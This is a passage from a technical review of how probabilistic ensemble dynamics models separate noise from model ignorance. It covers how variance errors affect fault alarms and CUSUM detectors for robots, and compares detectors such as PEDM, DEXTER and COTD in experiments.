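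Some correlation between the ignorance and noise estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous pictures are rarer in ImageNet and the networks learn them less well. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable part by correlating the models' ignorance estimates with the disagreement among human labellers, and found at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction and the distance from a picture's internal features to those of the training pictures. The distance method detected corrupted pictures best, but it had been trained on corruptions of the same type and strength, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of strength.

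These numbers don't transfer directly to dynamics models. In classification, a member's probabilities determine its noise estimate, so a member that gives two outcomes equal probability must predict a lot of noise. A Gaussian member outputs its mean and variance separately, so the members' means can differ widely while their predicted variances stay small.

In dynamics ensembles, the noise and disagreement estimates can be correlated for other reasons. Correct disagreement is about $s^2/n$, where $s^2$ is the noise variance and $n$ is the number of visits to a state. If a robot has visited all states equally often, noise and disagreement have a rank correlation of 1 even though the split is right. Errors that the members share also raise the variance output in the places where the fits are unstable and the means differ. In tests by Lu and colleagues on deterministic simulated robots, the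 largest variance output and the largest distance between means ranked the model's errors almost equally well, which suggests that they contained much of the same information. A high correlation is therefore a reason to run a reset or pair test, but it doesn't show that the split is wrong.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested only classification, because few other large datasets have several labels per input, and they acknowledge that models trained on little data may behave differently. The ranking of the methods also changed substantially between their two image collections on nine of the 13 tasks. A benchmark for dynamics would not need human labellers, because a simulator can be reset to any state repeatedly to measure the true noise there.

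### Whether two kinds are enough

Some researchers trace these failures to the concepts themselves. The standard definition, given in the survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), depends on whether the uncertainty is reducible. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the entropy split as arguably the most common entropy-based approach to predictive uncertainty in machine learning.

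Young proves that this definition and this measure can contradict each other. In a version of the example with two conditions, the hidden property fully determines the outcome in the unobserved condition, and the measure counts all 0.69 nats of uncertainty there as ignorance. One observation from that condition would remove all of this uncertainty, but no amount of data from the observed condition would reduce it. It is therefore noise if the definition refers to more training data.

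"Reducible" can be read as reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same data. Young accepts this reading but points out that whether uncertainty counts as reducible then depends on which data the agent can collect. A program that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by gathering more data from its usual source still relies on the literal definition.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, which objects that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, also questions whether noise and ignorance should add up to the total uncertainty. If a program relies on this sum to calculate an ensemble's ignorance as the total minus the noise, any error in the noise term causes an equal and opposite error in the ignorance term.

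Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) make the broadest criticism in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. For example, "aleatoric uncertainty" may refer to the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average entropy of the members' predictions, or the entropy that would remain after infinite data. These can differ, and the average entropy is only an estimate of the last one. Bickford Smith and colleagues interpret the strong correlations between aleatoric and epistemic estimates in benchmarks as a sign that both are inaccurate estimates from limited data.

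One proposal defines uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action. This is the variance when the task is to predict a number with squared error as the loss, and the entropy when the task is to give a whole distribution with negative log-likelihood as the loss. The reducible part is the expected drop in this loss after new data, and it depends on the loss, the learning method and how the data are collected.

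Suppose the vehicle trained on flat ground has an uncertain response to slopes, so its predicted change in speed at a tilt of 2 has a variance of 1.0. A thousand more transitions on flat ground are not expected to reduce this variance. With a noise variance of 0.01, a single transition at that tilt would reduce it to about 0.0099. This account lets the engineer compare the two ways of collecting data by how much each is expected to reduce the variance. However, the engineer has to predict what the new data will look like, usually with only the model whose accuracy is in question.

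Defenders of the split can reply that a program often needs only a ranking or a yes-or-no decision. If every disagreement is ten times too small, the ranking of states doesn't change, and neither does a decision based on a percentile of the same scores. Bickford Smith and colleagues provide some evidence for this defence from experiments on choosing which examples to label. Mutual information led to better models than total entropy did, even though it was a worse estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear in the long run. They suggest that mutual information tracks what a model learns from the next few examples, which is what matters when a program collects data in small steps. The survey adds that the source of an agent's uncertainty may be irrelevant when it is forced to make a decision.

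Gains in control, such as longer rollouts with Infoprop and safer routes with a noise penalty, support the same defence. But they show only that the estimates were good enough for those tasks, most of which had little or no real noise. An error that varies between states can still reverse a ranking, as when members count ignorance as noise only where they fit badly. Some methods also depend on the values themselves. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the members' variance outputs never understate the real noise. An engineer can't confirm this from a ranking and needs to measure the noise with resets or repeated transitions.

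## What a wrong split does to a mismatch alarm

Most mismatch alarms rely on the ensemble's variances, so a wrong variance leads to missed changes or false alarms. How much this matters depends on the score and on whether the alarm evaluates each step alone or adds up evidence over many steps.

### Three scores

Take one component of the next state. Let $V$ be the average variance output, $\bar\mu$ the average of the members' means and $D$ their disagreement. An alarm can use three scores:

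- the disagreement, $D$
- the squared residual, $r^2 = (s_{t+1} - \bar\mu)^2$
- the standardised residual, $z = r^2 / (V + D)$, which is the squared residual divided by the total variance.

**Disagreement** between ensemble members is computed without the observed outcome, so it misses changes that occur in familiar states. If the excavator's pump weakens during routine digging, positions and commands still match the training data, so the members agree as closely as before while the boom moves more slowly than they predict. Their agreement can only be evidence about the dynamics at the time the data were recorded, although researchers usually take it as evidence that the model matches the real dynamics, as Berger and colleagues describe. Disagreement rises after a change only if the change drives the system into unfamiliar states.

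Disagreement also varies in how well it predicts the model's error in unfamiliar states. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested an ensemble that predicts features of future observations. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy for the task, and 0.027 when they were random. Combining disagreement with a measure of how well the training data covered each case ranked the errors better overall.

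The squared residual uses the outcome, so it can detect a change in a familiar state, but it is also high in noisy states when nothing has changed. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) addresses the same problem in exploration rewards. It multiplies the prediction error by the variance across an ensemble's predictions, so the reward vanishes once the predictions converge. This works for exploration but would disable an alarm, because the variance in a familiar state is close to zero however large the residual becomes.

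Haider and colleagues' alarm is related to the squared residual, because the squared distances from its sampled predictions to the outcome average about $r^2 + V + D$. If the score is this average, a high variance output raises it instead of lowering it. They had better results with the smallest distance, which is close to zero whenever the outcome lies among the samples. With that score, an overstated variance can hide a change by spreading the samples out.

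The ensemble's **standardised residual** test is a version of one that control engineers have long used with the Kalman filter, whose measurement update Infoprop borrows. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compute the filter's residual covariance as the uncertainty of the state estimate plus the sensor noise, much as an ensemble adds disagreement to noise. If the residual is Gaussian and this covariance is right, the standardised residual follows a chi-squared distribution, so engineers can look up its thresholds. For one component, it averages 1 and exceeds 6.63 on 1% of steps.

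The average over many steps is a useful check on the variances. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) divides this average by the number of components and interprets a value above one as a sign that the covariance is too small or the estimates are biased. A value below one means that the covariance is too large. But the check covers only the total variance, so it can't show whether an error is in the noise term or in the ensemble disagreement.

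An ensemble predicts a mixture of Gaussians, for which the chi-squared threshold is only approximate. *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* (2019) computes a mixture's covariance the same way as the total variance, and derives the false-alarm rate as a weighted combination of the rates for each Gaussian. For five members with means from 0.8 to 1.2 and variances of 0.04, a nominal 1% test gives 0.8% false alarms if the outcomes follow the mixture, so the correction is small in this case.

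### Missed changes and false alarms on a single step

Suppose the true noise variance is 0.01 and the ensemble members agree on the correct mean, so the total variance equals the variance they output. An alarm with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% goes off when the residual exceeds 2.58 predicted standard deviations in either direction. Then the system changes, and the next state shifts by 0.3, or three true standard deviations.

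| Variance output | Residual needed for an alarm | False alarms before the change | Steps with an alarm after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (correct) | 0.26 | 1% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | less than one in 100 million | 0.3% |
| 0.005 | 0.18 | 7% | 88% |

The alarm usually detects the shift within one or two steps when the variance is correct. If the variance is overstated fivefold, detection takes about 350 steps on average, or seven seconds at 50 steps per second. If the variance is set to half its true value, the alarm detects the shift sooner, but it produces more than three false alarms per second before any change. Errors that all members share can cause the variance to be overstated, and networks that memorise their training data can cause it to be understated.

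The robot on unseen ice is an example of overstated noise. Its ensemble members output a variance of 0.05, although the velocity on dry ground has a variance of only 0.01. Suppose a motor fault lowers the velocity on dry ground by 0.3. The new velocity falls between the normal values for dry ground and for ice, so the alarm goes off on only about 0.01% of steps. If the robot had an ice sensor and the members used it, the rate would be 66%. The alarm misses the fault even though 0.05 is the correct variance given the robot's state description.

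When an alarm combines several state components, one wrong variance can make the alarm unreliable. Suppose an alarm sums the squared standardised residuals of the hopper's 11 components and uses the 1% chi-squared threshold of 24.7. If the ensemble predicts a tenth of the true variance for one component, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 24%.

Separate tests for each component would at least show where the problem is. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) observes that global changes to a system often cause small errors in many state variables, while local changes cause larger errors in a few. It suggests monitoring individual variables or clusters of them for local changes. When the variances are correct, a shift of three standard deviations in one of 11 components triggers the summed test 24% of the time and separate tests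 with the same overall false-alarm rate 38% of the time. A shift of one standard deviation in every component triggers the summed test 33% of the time and the separate tests 11% of the time.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A 1% test on every step produces a false alarm every two seconds at 50 steps per second, which is too many for most machines. A stricter threshold would miss small changes. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) asks how often an agent must observe something unlikely before it concludes that the dynamics have changed, and names the separation of noise from ignorance as a particular difficulty. The cumulative sum method, CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, answers the question for a known type of change. It keeps a running total of the evidence,

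$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(r_t)}{p_0(r_t)}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the density of the residual before the change and $p_1$ the density after it. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Before a change, the logarithm is negative on average (*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives its mean as minus a KL divergence), and the maximum with zero keeps the total from falling without limit. After a change, the logarithm is positive on average and the total climbs.

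For a Gaussian residual with assumed variance $v$, and an alarm designed for a shift of $\delta$, the evidence from one step is

$$\ln\frac{p_1(r_t)}{p_0(r_t)} = \frac{\delta}{v}\left(r_t - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

After a shift of exactly $\delta$, this averages $\delta^2/2v$ per step, which is the KL divergence between the two densities if the assumed variance is right. Lorden proved in 1971 that this divergence limits how quickly any alarm can detect the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to text from language models, explains that an alarm averaging at least $\gamma$ steps between false alarms needs $\ln\gamma$ nats of evidence, and that each step after the change adds the divergence on average. CUSUM approaches this limit as $\gamma$ grows.

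Suppose the design shift is 0.1, one true standard deviation, and the threshold is $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.2$, which guarantees an average of at least 10,000 steps between false alarms.

| Assumed variance | Evidence per step after the shift | Steps to detect it | Guaranteed average steps between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (correct) | 0.5 nats | about 18 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 nats | about 92 | 10²⁰ |
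| 0.005 | 1 nat | about 9 | 100 |

The assumed variance only scales the running total. Multiplying the assumed variance by five divides all the evidence by five, which has the same effect as a threshold five times higher. Detection then takes about five times as long, and false alarms practically disappear. Halving the assumed variance doubles the evidence, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 4.6. The false-alarm guarantee then falls from 10,000 steps to 100, or two seconds of operation.

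A CUSUM can also fail because the change is smaller than its design shift. With $\delta = 0.1$, a real shift of 0.04 gives negative evidence on average, because it is closer to zero than to 0.1. *Misspecified and Asymptotically Minimax Robust Quickest Change Diagnosis* (2020) proves that the worst-case delay of a CUSUM with wrong densities is at most about the threshold divided by the average evidence per step, if that average is positive. Even small errors in the densities matter. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) simulated sequences of yes-or-no outcomes with a change at observation 50, and set both probabilities in the CUSUM too high by 0.1. In every case, the CUSUM did substantially worse than a method that does not need to know the original probability.

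The agent's actions also affect the delay. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) expresses the divergence for a given policy, and a larger divergence means a shorter delay. If a worn motor delivers 10% less speed per unit of command, the shift is proportional to the command. A robot that uses half the command produces a quarter of the evidence per step, even if the alarm is tuned to the smaller shift.

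### When a wrong variance blinds a CUSUM

The direction and size of a change are often unknown. Murguia and Ruths therefore add up standardised residuals and subtract a fixed bias $b$ at each step:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - b)$$

Large residuals of either sign increase the total. The bias has to exceed the average standardised residual of the unchanged system, which is 1 for one component with the correct variance. Otherwise the total drifts upwards and eventually causes a false alarm, however high the threshold.

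With a bias of 1.5 and the same shift of 0.1, the correct variance makes the average standardised residual rise from 1 to 2, so the total gains 0.5 per step and the alarm goes off. With an assumed variance of 0.05, the average rises only from 0.2 to 0.4. The total then loses about 1.1 per step when it is above zero, and the alarm almost never goes off. The total tends to grow only for shifts above about 0.25, compared with 0.07 for the correct variance. With an assumed variance of 0.005, the average is already 2 before any change, so the total gains 0.5 per step and a higher threshold only delays the false alarms.

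In the version with a known shift, the same fivefold overstatement made detection slower but still certain. The results differ because the bias is a fixed number that does not shrink with the scores.

### Errors that a threshold cancels

The thresholds in all these examples came from theory. In practice, an engineer usually runs the alarm on clean data, recorded when nothing had changed, and sets the threshold so that false alarms are as rare as required. This cancels any error in the variance that is the same everywhere.

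Suppose the ensemble always outputs five times the true variance. Every standardised residual is then a fifth of its correct value, and so is the 99th percentile of the clean scores. If the engineer uses that percentile as the threshold, the alarm again goes off at a residual of 0.26 and detects the shift of 0.3 on 66% of steps. For a CUSUM with a known shift, dividing the threshold by five also restores the original alarm exactly. For a CUSUM with a bias, the engineer has to adjust both the bias and the threshold.

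Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, set both the bias and the threshold from clean data. They use the average clean score as the bias, then run the CUSUM on further clean episodes and record its highest value in each. They set the threshold at the percentile of these values that gives the desired share of episodes with a false alarm. Because the bias equals the clean average, the total has no downward drift on clean data and would eventually reach any threshold on a machine that runs without interruption. The procedure therefore suits tasks with episodes of limited length.

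### Errors that a threshold does not cancel

A single threshold can't correct an error that varies between states. Suppose a robot spends half its time in a quiet region with a noise variance of 0.01 and half in a noisy region with 0.09. The ensemble predicts the means correctly but outputs the average variance, 0.05, in both regions. This could happen if the layers that feed the variance output keep only information that helps predict the mean. The table shows how often an alarm goes off before and after a shift of 0.3.

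| Variances and threshold | Quiet region: false alarms | Quiet region: shift detected | Noisy region: false alarms | Noisy region: shift detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct variances, theoretical 1% threshold | 1% | 66% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.05 everywhere, theoretical 1% threshold | almost none | 0.3% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.05 everywhere, threshold for 1% false alarms on clean data | almost none | 0.003% | 2% | 9% |

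With the theoretical threshold, the alarm goes off too often, on 2.7% of clean steps. Raising the threshold brings the overall rate down to exactly 1%, so the alarm looks correct on clean data. But all the false alarms come from the noisy region, and the higher threshold makes detection in the quiet region about 85 times rarer. There, the alarm takes about 29,000 steps on average to detect a shift of three standard deviations, or almost ten minutes at 50 steps per second.

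The plain squared residual gives the same result as the last row. When the threshold is set from clean data, dividing every score by the same 0.05 scales the threshold too, so the same scores exceed it. The variance output helps an alarm only as far as it tracks how the real noise changes from state to state.

If the clean data come only from the quiet region, the errors are false alarms instead. The threshold is then a residual of 0.26, and when the robot first enters the noisy region, the alarm goes off on 39% of steps even though the transition law has not changed.

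The first row also shows that noise limits every alarm, even one with perfect variances. A shift of 0.3 triggers an alarm on only 6% of steps in the noisy region, because it equals one standard deviation of the noise there. A CUSUM designed for this shift accumulates 0.5 nats of evidence per step in the noisy region and 4.5 in the quiet region, so it takes nine times longer to detect the same fault where the system is noisy. Only a state description that explains some of the noise would shorten the delay.

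An engineer can set a separate threshold for each region, or divide each score by the clean average for its region. Either method needs enough clean data in every region. With 100 transitions, the 99th percentile is roughly the largest value observed. Mittag and colleagues calibrate by time step instead of region. They found that clean scores drift within an episode, and that errors typically rise late in a sequence and near contacts. Their method subtracts the clean average for each time step and divides by the clean standard deviation. This helps when every episode follows a similar schedule, as in a repeated reaching task, but an excavator may be in any state at the 200th step of its working day.

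The clean data must also come from actual operation. *TRIAGE* (2026), which monitors robots for both corrupted observations and changed dynamics, reports that prediction errors are typically larger while the controller runs than in offline tests, because successive states on a trajectory are strongly correlated. A threshold set on shuffled offline transitions would therefore tend to be too low.

### Dividing by noise alone or by the total

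Some of the residual in an unfamiliar state comes from the model's own error. Suppose the true noise variance is 0.01 and the squared error of the predicted mean averages 0.04 across states, which the ensemble's disagreement estimates correctly. An alarm that divides the squared residual by the noise variance alone goes off on 25% of steps, although the system has not changed. An alarm that divides by the total variance of 0.05 goes off on 1% of steps, but it is less sensitive to real changes. A shift of 0.3 triggers the first alarm on about 58% of steps and the second on about 11%.

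The two versions of the alarm are nearly the same in familiar states, where ensemble disagreement is close to zero, but they differ in states the model knows poorly. Dividing by noise alone suits an engineer who wants to know wherever the model is wrong, including where it never learned the dynamics, while dividing by the total of noise and disagreement is better for checking whether the machine has changed since the data were recorded. Both versions rely on the model's variance output, so an understated noise term causes false alarms in either.

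For a single step, the total variance is all that the second alarm needs, and a wrong split with the right total does no harm. This is no longer true when the alarm combines several steps. Noise is different on each step and averages out, while the model's error at a given state is the same on every visit. The average of 25 residuals from nearly the same state should therefore have variance

$$\frac{V}{25} + D$$

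and the two parts have to be right separately.

Suppose again that the total is 0.05. If it is all noise, the average of 25 residuals has a standard deviation of 0.045. If 0.01 is noise and 0.04 is ignorance, the standard deviation is 0.20. Confusing the two cases has opposite effects:

- **Ignorance counted as noise.** The alarm expects the average residual to stay within 0.12 of zero. Because the mean is typically off by 0.2, the alarm goes off in about 57% of such states, although nothing has changed.
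- **Noise counted as ignorance.** The alarm tolerates average residuals up to 0.52. A real shift of 0.3, which a correct split would detect almost every time after 25 steps, practically never triggers it.

An ordinary CUSUM adds up evidence as if the residuals were independent, so it treats the total variance as noise. This is justified for a correctly tuned Kalman filter, which uses each measurement to correct its estimate and so has uncorrelated successive residuals. An ensemble with fixed weights repeats its error, and the CUSUM accumulates it. To prevent this, an engineer can subtract the average clean residual in each region before adding up the evidence, or retrain the ensemble until its members' disagreement is small compared with the noise.

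### When only the noise changes

A system can become noisier without any change in its average behaviour. For example, a worn tyre may slip by more varied amounts while its average speed stays the same. The members' mean predictions then stay correct and their disagreement does not change, so the alarm has to rely on the size of the residuals.

Suppose the noise variance rises from 0.01 to 0.04. If the ensemble outputs the correct original variance, the 1% test on single steps goes off on 20% of steps after the change. If it overstated the variance as 0.05 from the start, the test goes off on 0.4% of steps, because 0.05 is already larger than the new noise variance.

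A CUSUM can detect a change in variance alone if it compares two densities with the same mean and different variances. *An Evaluation of Real-time Adaptive Sampling Change Point Detection Algorithm using KCUSUM* (2024) gives an example in which the variance rises from 1 to 4 at step 200 and the mean stays at 1. With a threshold of 10, the alarm goes off at step 212. This matches the theory, since the fourfold increase in variance adds an average of $\tfrac12(4 - 1 - \ln 4) = 0.81$ nats per step to the statistic, which gives an expected delay of about $10/0.81 \approx 12$ steps.

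If the alarm assumes an original variance of 0.05 and looks for a fourfold increase to 0.2, a real increase from 0.01 to 0.04 contributes an average of about −0.39 nats of evidence per step. The evidence is negative because the new variance is still below the assumed original, so the running total rarely rises above zero. Lowering the threshold doesn't make the evidence accumulate, so the engineer has to correct the assumed variance. This is simple if the variance is wrong by the same factor everywhere, because the average squared standardised residual on clean data gives that factor.

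Noise can also fall, for example when a wet floor dries. An alarm that reacts only to large residuals then fires even less often, although the learned noise is now too high and a cautious planner would avoid states that have become safe. A test for a fourfold decrease accumulates only 0.32 nats of evidence per step, so it needs about 31 steps to reach a threshold of 10.

The noise can even change while its variance stays the same. Nasvytis and colleagues simulated noise of constant magnitude that starts out independent from step to step and then becomes correlated, as when dirt on a camera lens shifts every reading in the same direction. Each residual then looks normal on its own, and a detector that judges single transitions did little better than chance in most of their settings. The average product of successive residuals can reveal such a change. If the residuals are independent with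 variance 0.01, the product averages zero, and the mean of 100 products has a standard error of 0.001. A correlation of 0.95 would raise the average to 0.0095. Repeated errors in the ensemble's mean prediction can also raise it, so it has to be compared with the average on clean data.

### Reading disagreement and residual together

Disagreement and the standardised residual react to different things, so an engineer can learn more from both than from either one alone. "High" here means above a threshold set using clean data.

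| Disagreement | Standardised residual | Usual reading | How the reading can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Familiar state, and the system behaves as learned | Overstated noise hides a real change |
| Low | High | Familiar state, and the system has changed | The noise is understated, or all members share an error |
| High | Low | Unfamiliar state, and the outcome is within the wide prediction | Noise in the training data keeps disagreement high in a well-known state |
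| High | High | Unfamiliar state, and the model is further off than the members' disagreement suggests | Five members happen to lie too close together, although the system has not changed |

Low disagreement with a high standardised residual is the strongest sign of a change, but it can also occur when the learned law was wrong from the beginning. For the excavator at full command, the members agree on a speed that is too high by 0.4. With the variance bounds in place, the standardised residual is at least 15, far above the 1% threshold of 6.63, even though the machine is unchanged.

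*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* warns against treating prediction error as a direct measure of safety, because the error doesn't reveal a deviation's cause or practical importance. It proposes using prior knowledge to weight the errors of different state variables, or training the agent to respond to the errors. With weighting, a small error in a joint near its mechanical limit could count for more than a large one elsewhere.

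High disagreement with a low residual also deserves attention, because it can mean that a robot is in unfamiliar territory where each transition is still easy to predict, such as a vehicle that has left its test ground and is driving on smooth asphalt. Mittag and colleagues point out that transition models can't detect this kind of displacement, so they also score each state and action by its distance from the average of the clean data, scaled by the spread of that data. Disagreement may catch the displacement too, but if all members extrapolate in the same way, disagreement and the residual both stay low, and only the distance score shows that the vehicle is somewhere new.

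## How alarms and safety filters perform in experiments

Alarms built on probabilistic ensembles detect strong faults in simulated robots well. But most of these robots have little or no inherent noise, so the experiments barely test how well an alarm separates noise from ignorance. The usual success measure also overstated how well some alarms worked, because their scores change during an episode even when nothing is wrong.

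### How PEDM scores a transition

Haider and colleagues call their alarm PEDM, for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. They run a trained agent for 50 episodes, train a five-member ensemble on 45 of them, and use the other five episodes to set the alarm threshold. At each step, they sample 200 next states from each member and compute each of the 1,000 samples' squared error against the observed next state, averaged over the state's components.

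These distances must then become one score. One option is their average. For a single component, a sample differs from the observed state by its own scatter around the ensemble's mean plus the residual $r$. The scatter averages to zero, so the cross term disappears, and the average squared distance is

$$r^2 + V + D$$

where $V$ is the average variance output and $D$ the disagreement. If the ensemble is accurate, $r^2$ averages the noise variance and $V$ equals it, so the noise enters the score twice. In the robot with a quiet region (noise variance 0.01) and a noisy one (0.09), the clean score averages about 0.02 in the quiet region and 0.18 in the noisy one. A fault that shifts the next state by 0.3 raises the quiet region's score to only 0.11, still below the clean average in the noisy region. Dividing the squared residual by the noise variance would instead raise the quiet region's score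 from 1 to 10.

Haider and colleagues compared the average, median, maximum and minimum, and adopted the minimum, which did best in all their tests. They reason that one correct prediction is enough to call a transition normal. For a single component, the minimum crudely accounts for the noise. A thousand draws from a Gaussian typically reach about 3.2 standard deviations to either side of the mean, so the score is close to zero for outcomes within that range and rises beyond it.

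Using the smallest distance works less well when the state has more components, because even the nearest of 1,000 samples is not very close. With 20 components of equal, independent noise, the smallest distance is still about 0.7 times the noise variance. A noisy region with nine times the variance of a clean one therefore gets nine times the score, as it would with the average.

Disagreement spreads the samples out as well, so PEDM is less likely to go off where its members disagree.

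### PEDM on strong and weak faults

The tests used four simulated robots: a pole on a cart, the half-cheetah, an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher), and an arm that pushes an object (Pusher). Haider and colleagues changed the mass of the body parts, scaled or offset the actions, added noise to them, or pushed one body part with a constant force. Severe faults changed the original values by up to 100%, and minor ones by 1%.

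The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Faults and score | Pole on cart | Half-cheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor faults, PEDM | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Severe faults, PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
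| Severe faults, distance to the nearest recorded transitions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Severe faults, variance of the samples | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Severe faults, probability density of the outcome | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Severe faults, probability of an outcome at least as extreme | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

PEDM missed the minor faults, but these changed the agent's reward by at most 1%, and Haider and colleagues consider missing them acceptable. On severe faults, PEDM matched or beat every competing method.

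The total variance of the samples detected anomalies no better than chance on two robots. Haider and colleagues suspect that the members often make similar, overconfident predictions on anomalous states. On the cart, another likely cause is that the agent stayed in states that the training data covered well. It corrected even strong disturbances and lost only 2% of its reward. A score that ignores the outcome can't detect a fault in such states, as with the excavator's weakening pump.

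The two probability scores divide the residual by the predicted spread, as the standardised residual does, yet they did worse than the raw distance on the half-cheetah. Haider and colleagues attribute this to how densities behave in high dimensions, where tiny prediction errors can dominate. The problem is worst in a deterministic simulator, where the predicted variance can become so small that a harmless error produces a large score. The ranking could reverse on robots with substantial noise.

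Choosing the threshold was harder than ranking the steps. Haider and colleagues tested the highest clean score and the average clean score as thresholds, and compared them by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty steps detected. The highest clean score worked better on the cart (0.92 against 0.62) but worse on the half-cheetah (0.60 against 0.83). The half-cheetah's episodes are 1,000 steps long, so its five validation episodes contain more extreme scores and the maximum is too high. A threshold set at the maximum depends on how much clean data the engineer has.

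Haider and colleagues also ran PEDM on the benchmark of Danesh and Fern, using its four sensor faults: random noise, sensor shutdown, miscalibration and gradual drift. Danesh and Fern's detector is a recurrent network that predicts future states from past ones. PEDM had a higher average AUROC than this detector in three of seven environments and a lower one in four, with values from 0.85 to 1.00. On the cart, PEDM detected added Gaussian noise perfectly but drift with an AUROC of only 0.57. The comparison is rough, because Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier detector's results and copied them from the original paper.

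### Noise that becomes correlated

Nasvytis and colleagues provide the clearest test on a system that is noisy even in normal operation. In their tests of correlated noise, they train both the agent and the detectors under independent noise. From a random moment on, each noise value depends on the one from one or two steps earlier. The noise affects only the observations in one version (ARNO) and the state itself in another (ARNS). Light, medium and strong noise reduce the agent's reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%, respectively.

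Their detector, DEXTER, has no model of the dynamics. It takes the last ten values of each state component, computes many statistics such as peaks and autocorrelations, and passes them to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and scores a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. DEXTER+C adds up the scores with CUSUM, using a threshold meant to cause false alarms in 1% of clean episodes. PEDM+C does the same with PEDM's scores.

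*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduces DEXTER's 794 statistics per component to two, the mean of the window and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the others in the window. The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the average number of steps until the alarm, where about 200 means the alarm practically never went off.

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE | Steps, PEDM+C | Steps, DEXTER+C |
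|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, observation noise, medium, one-step correlation | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 133 | 13 |
| Cart, state noise, medium, one-step correlation | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 53 | 18 |
| Reacher, observation noise, strong, one-step correlation | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 18 | 12 |
| Reacher, state noise, medium, one-step correlation | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 201 | 194 |
| Reacher, state noise, medium, two-step correlation | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 201 | 61 |

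PEDM averaged an AUROC of 0.59 with observation noise and 0.57 with state noise. Even an ensemble that perfectly separated model ignorance from inherent noise would do badly on this test, because each residual still looks normal on its own. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the variance outputs are right.

DEEDEE did at least as well as DEXTER in seven of 12 tests with observation noise and better in 10 of 12 with state noise. In the table by Aljaafari and colleagues, PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82 on Reacher with strong observation noise, although they write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with observation noise. Training took about two seconds for DEEDEE, four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. However, DEEDEE has two more settings than DEXTER, and Aljaafari and colleagues tuned one of these on 100 extra episodes.

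PEDM outperforms DEXTER on severe faults in the dynamics, reversing the earlier order. Nasvytis and colleagues repeated the faults from the PEDM tests and found an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 for PEDM on the cart, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER. PEDM+C detected these faults within three steps on average, while DEXTER+C needed 50 or more. DEXTER's ten-step window delays its response to a sudden change, whereas PEDM's one-step model responds to the first wrong prediction. They suggest combining the two kinds of detector.

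In the same experiments, a high AUROC didn't guarantee a useful alarm. On the Reacher, PEDM separated faulty from normal steps with an AUROC of at least 0.95 for four of the five severe faults. Yet PEDM+C took 53 steps on average to detect one of these four faults and more than 190 for the other three, so it almost never went off for those three. The threshold may be the cause, because it is set from the highest running totals in clean episodes. A few large prediction errors early in a clean episode, when the arm moves fastest, would make it too high.

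### A guarantee that comes from normal data

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gaussian members with five conditional variational autoencoders. Given the current state, each network compresses the next state into a few random variables and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the transition was rare in training. The alarm, called COTD, goes off only if all five errors exceed a threshold.

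COTD sets its threshold using conformal prediction, which ranks a new score among scores from known data. It sorts the reconstruction errors from normal operation and uses the one at a chosen fraction $\delta$ of the list as the threshold. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees detection of at least $1-\delta$ of all abnormal transitions.

The calibration alone doesn't support that claim. It uses only normal transitions, so it determines how often those exceed the threshold but places no limit on how often a fault with small reconstruction errors goes undetected. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the threshold lies at the 5th percentile of normal errors, and about 95% of normal errors exceed it. Requiring five networks to agree lowers the false-alarm rate by an amount that depends on how similar their errors are. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings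 a high false-alarm rate, and they chose the ensemble's size to reduce false alarms.

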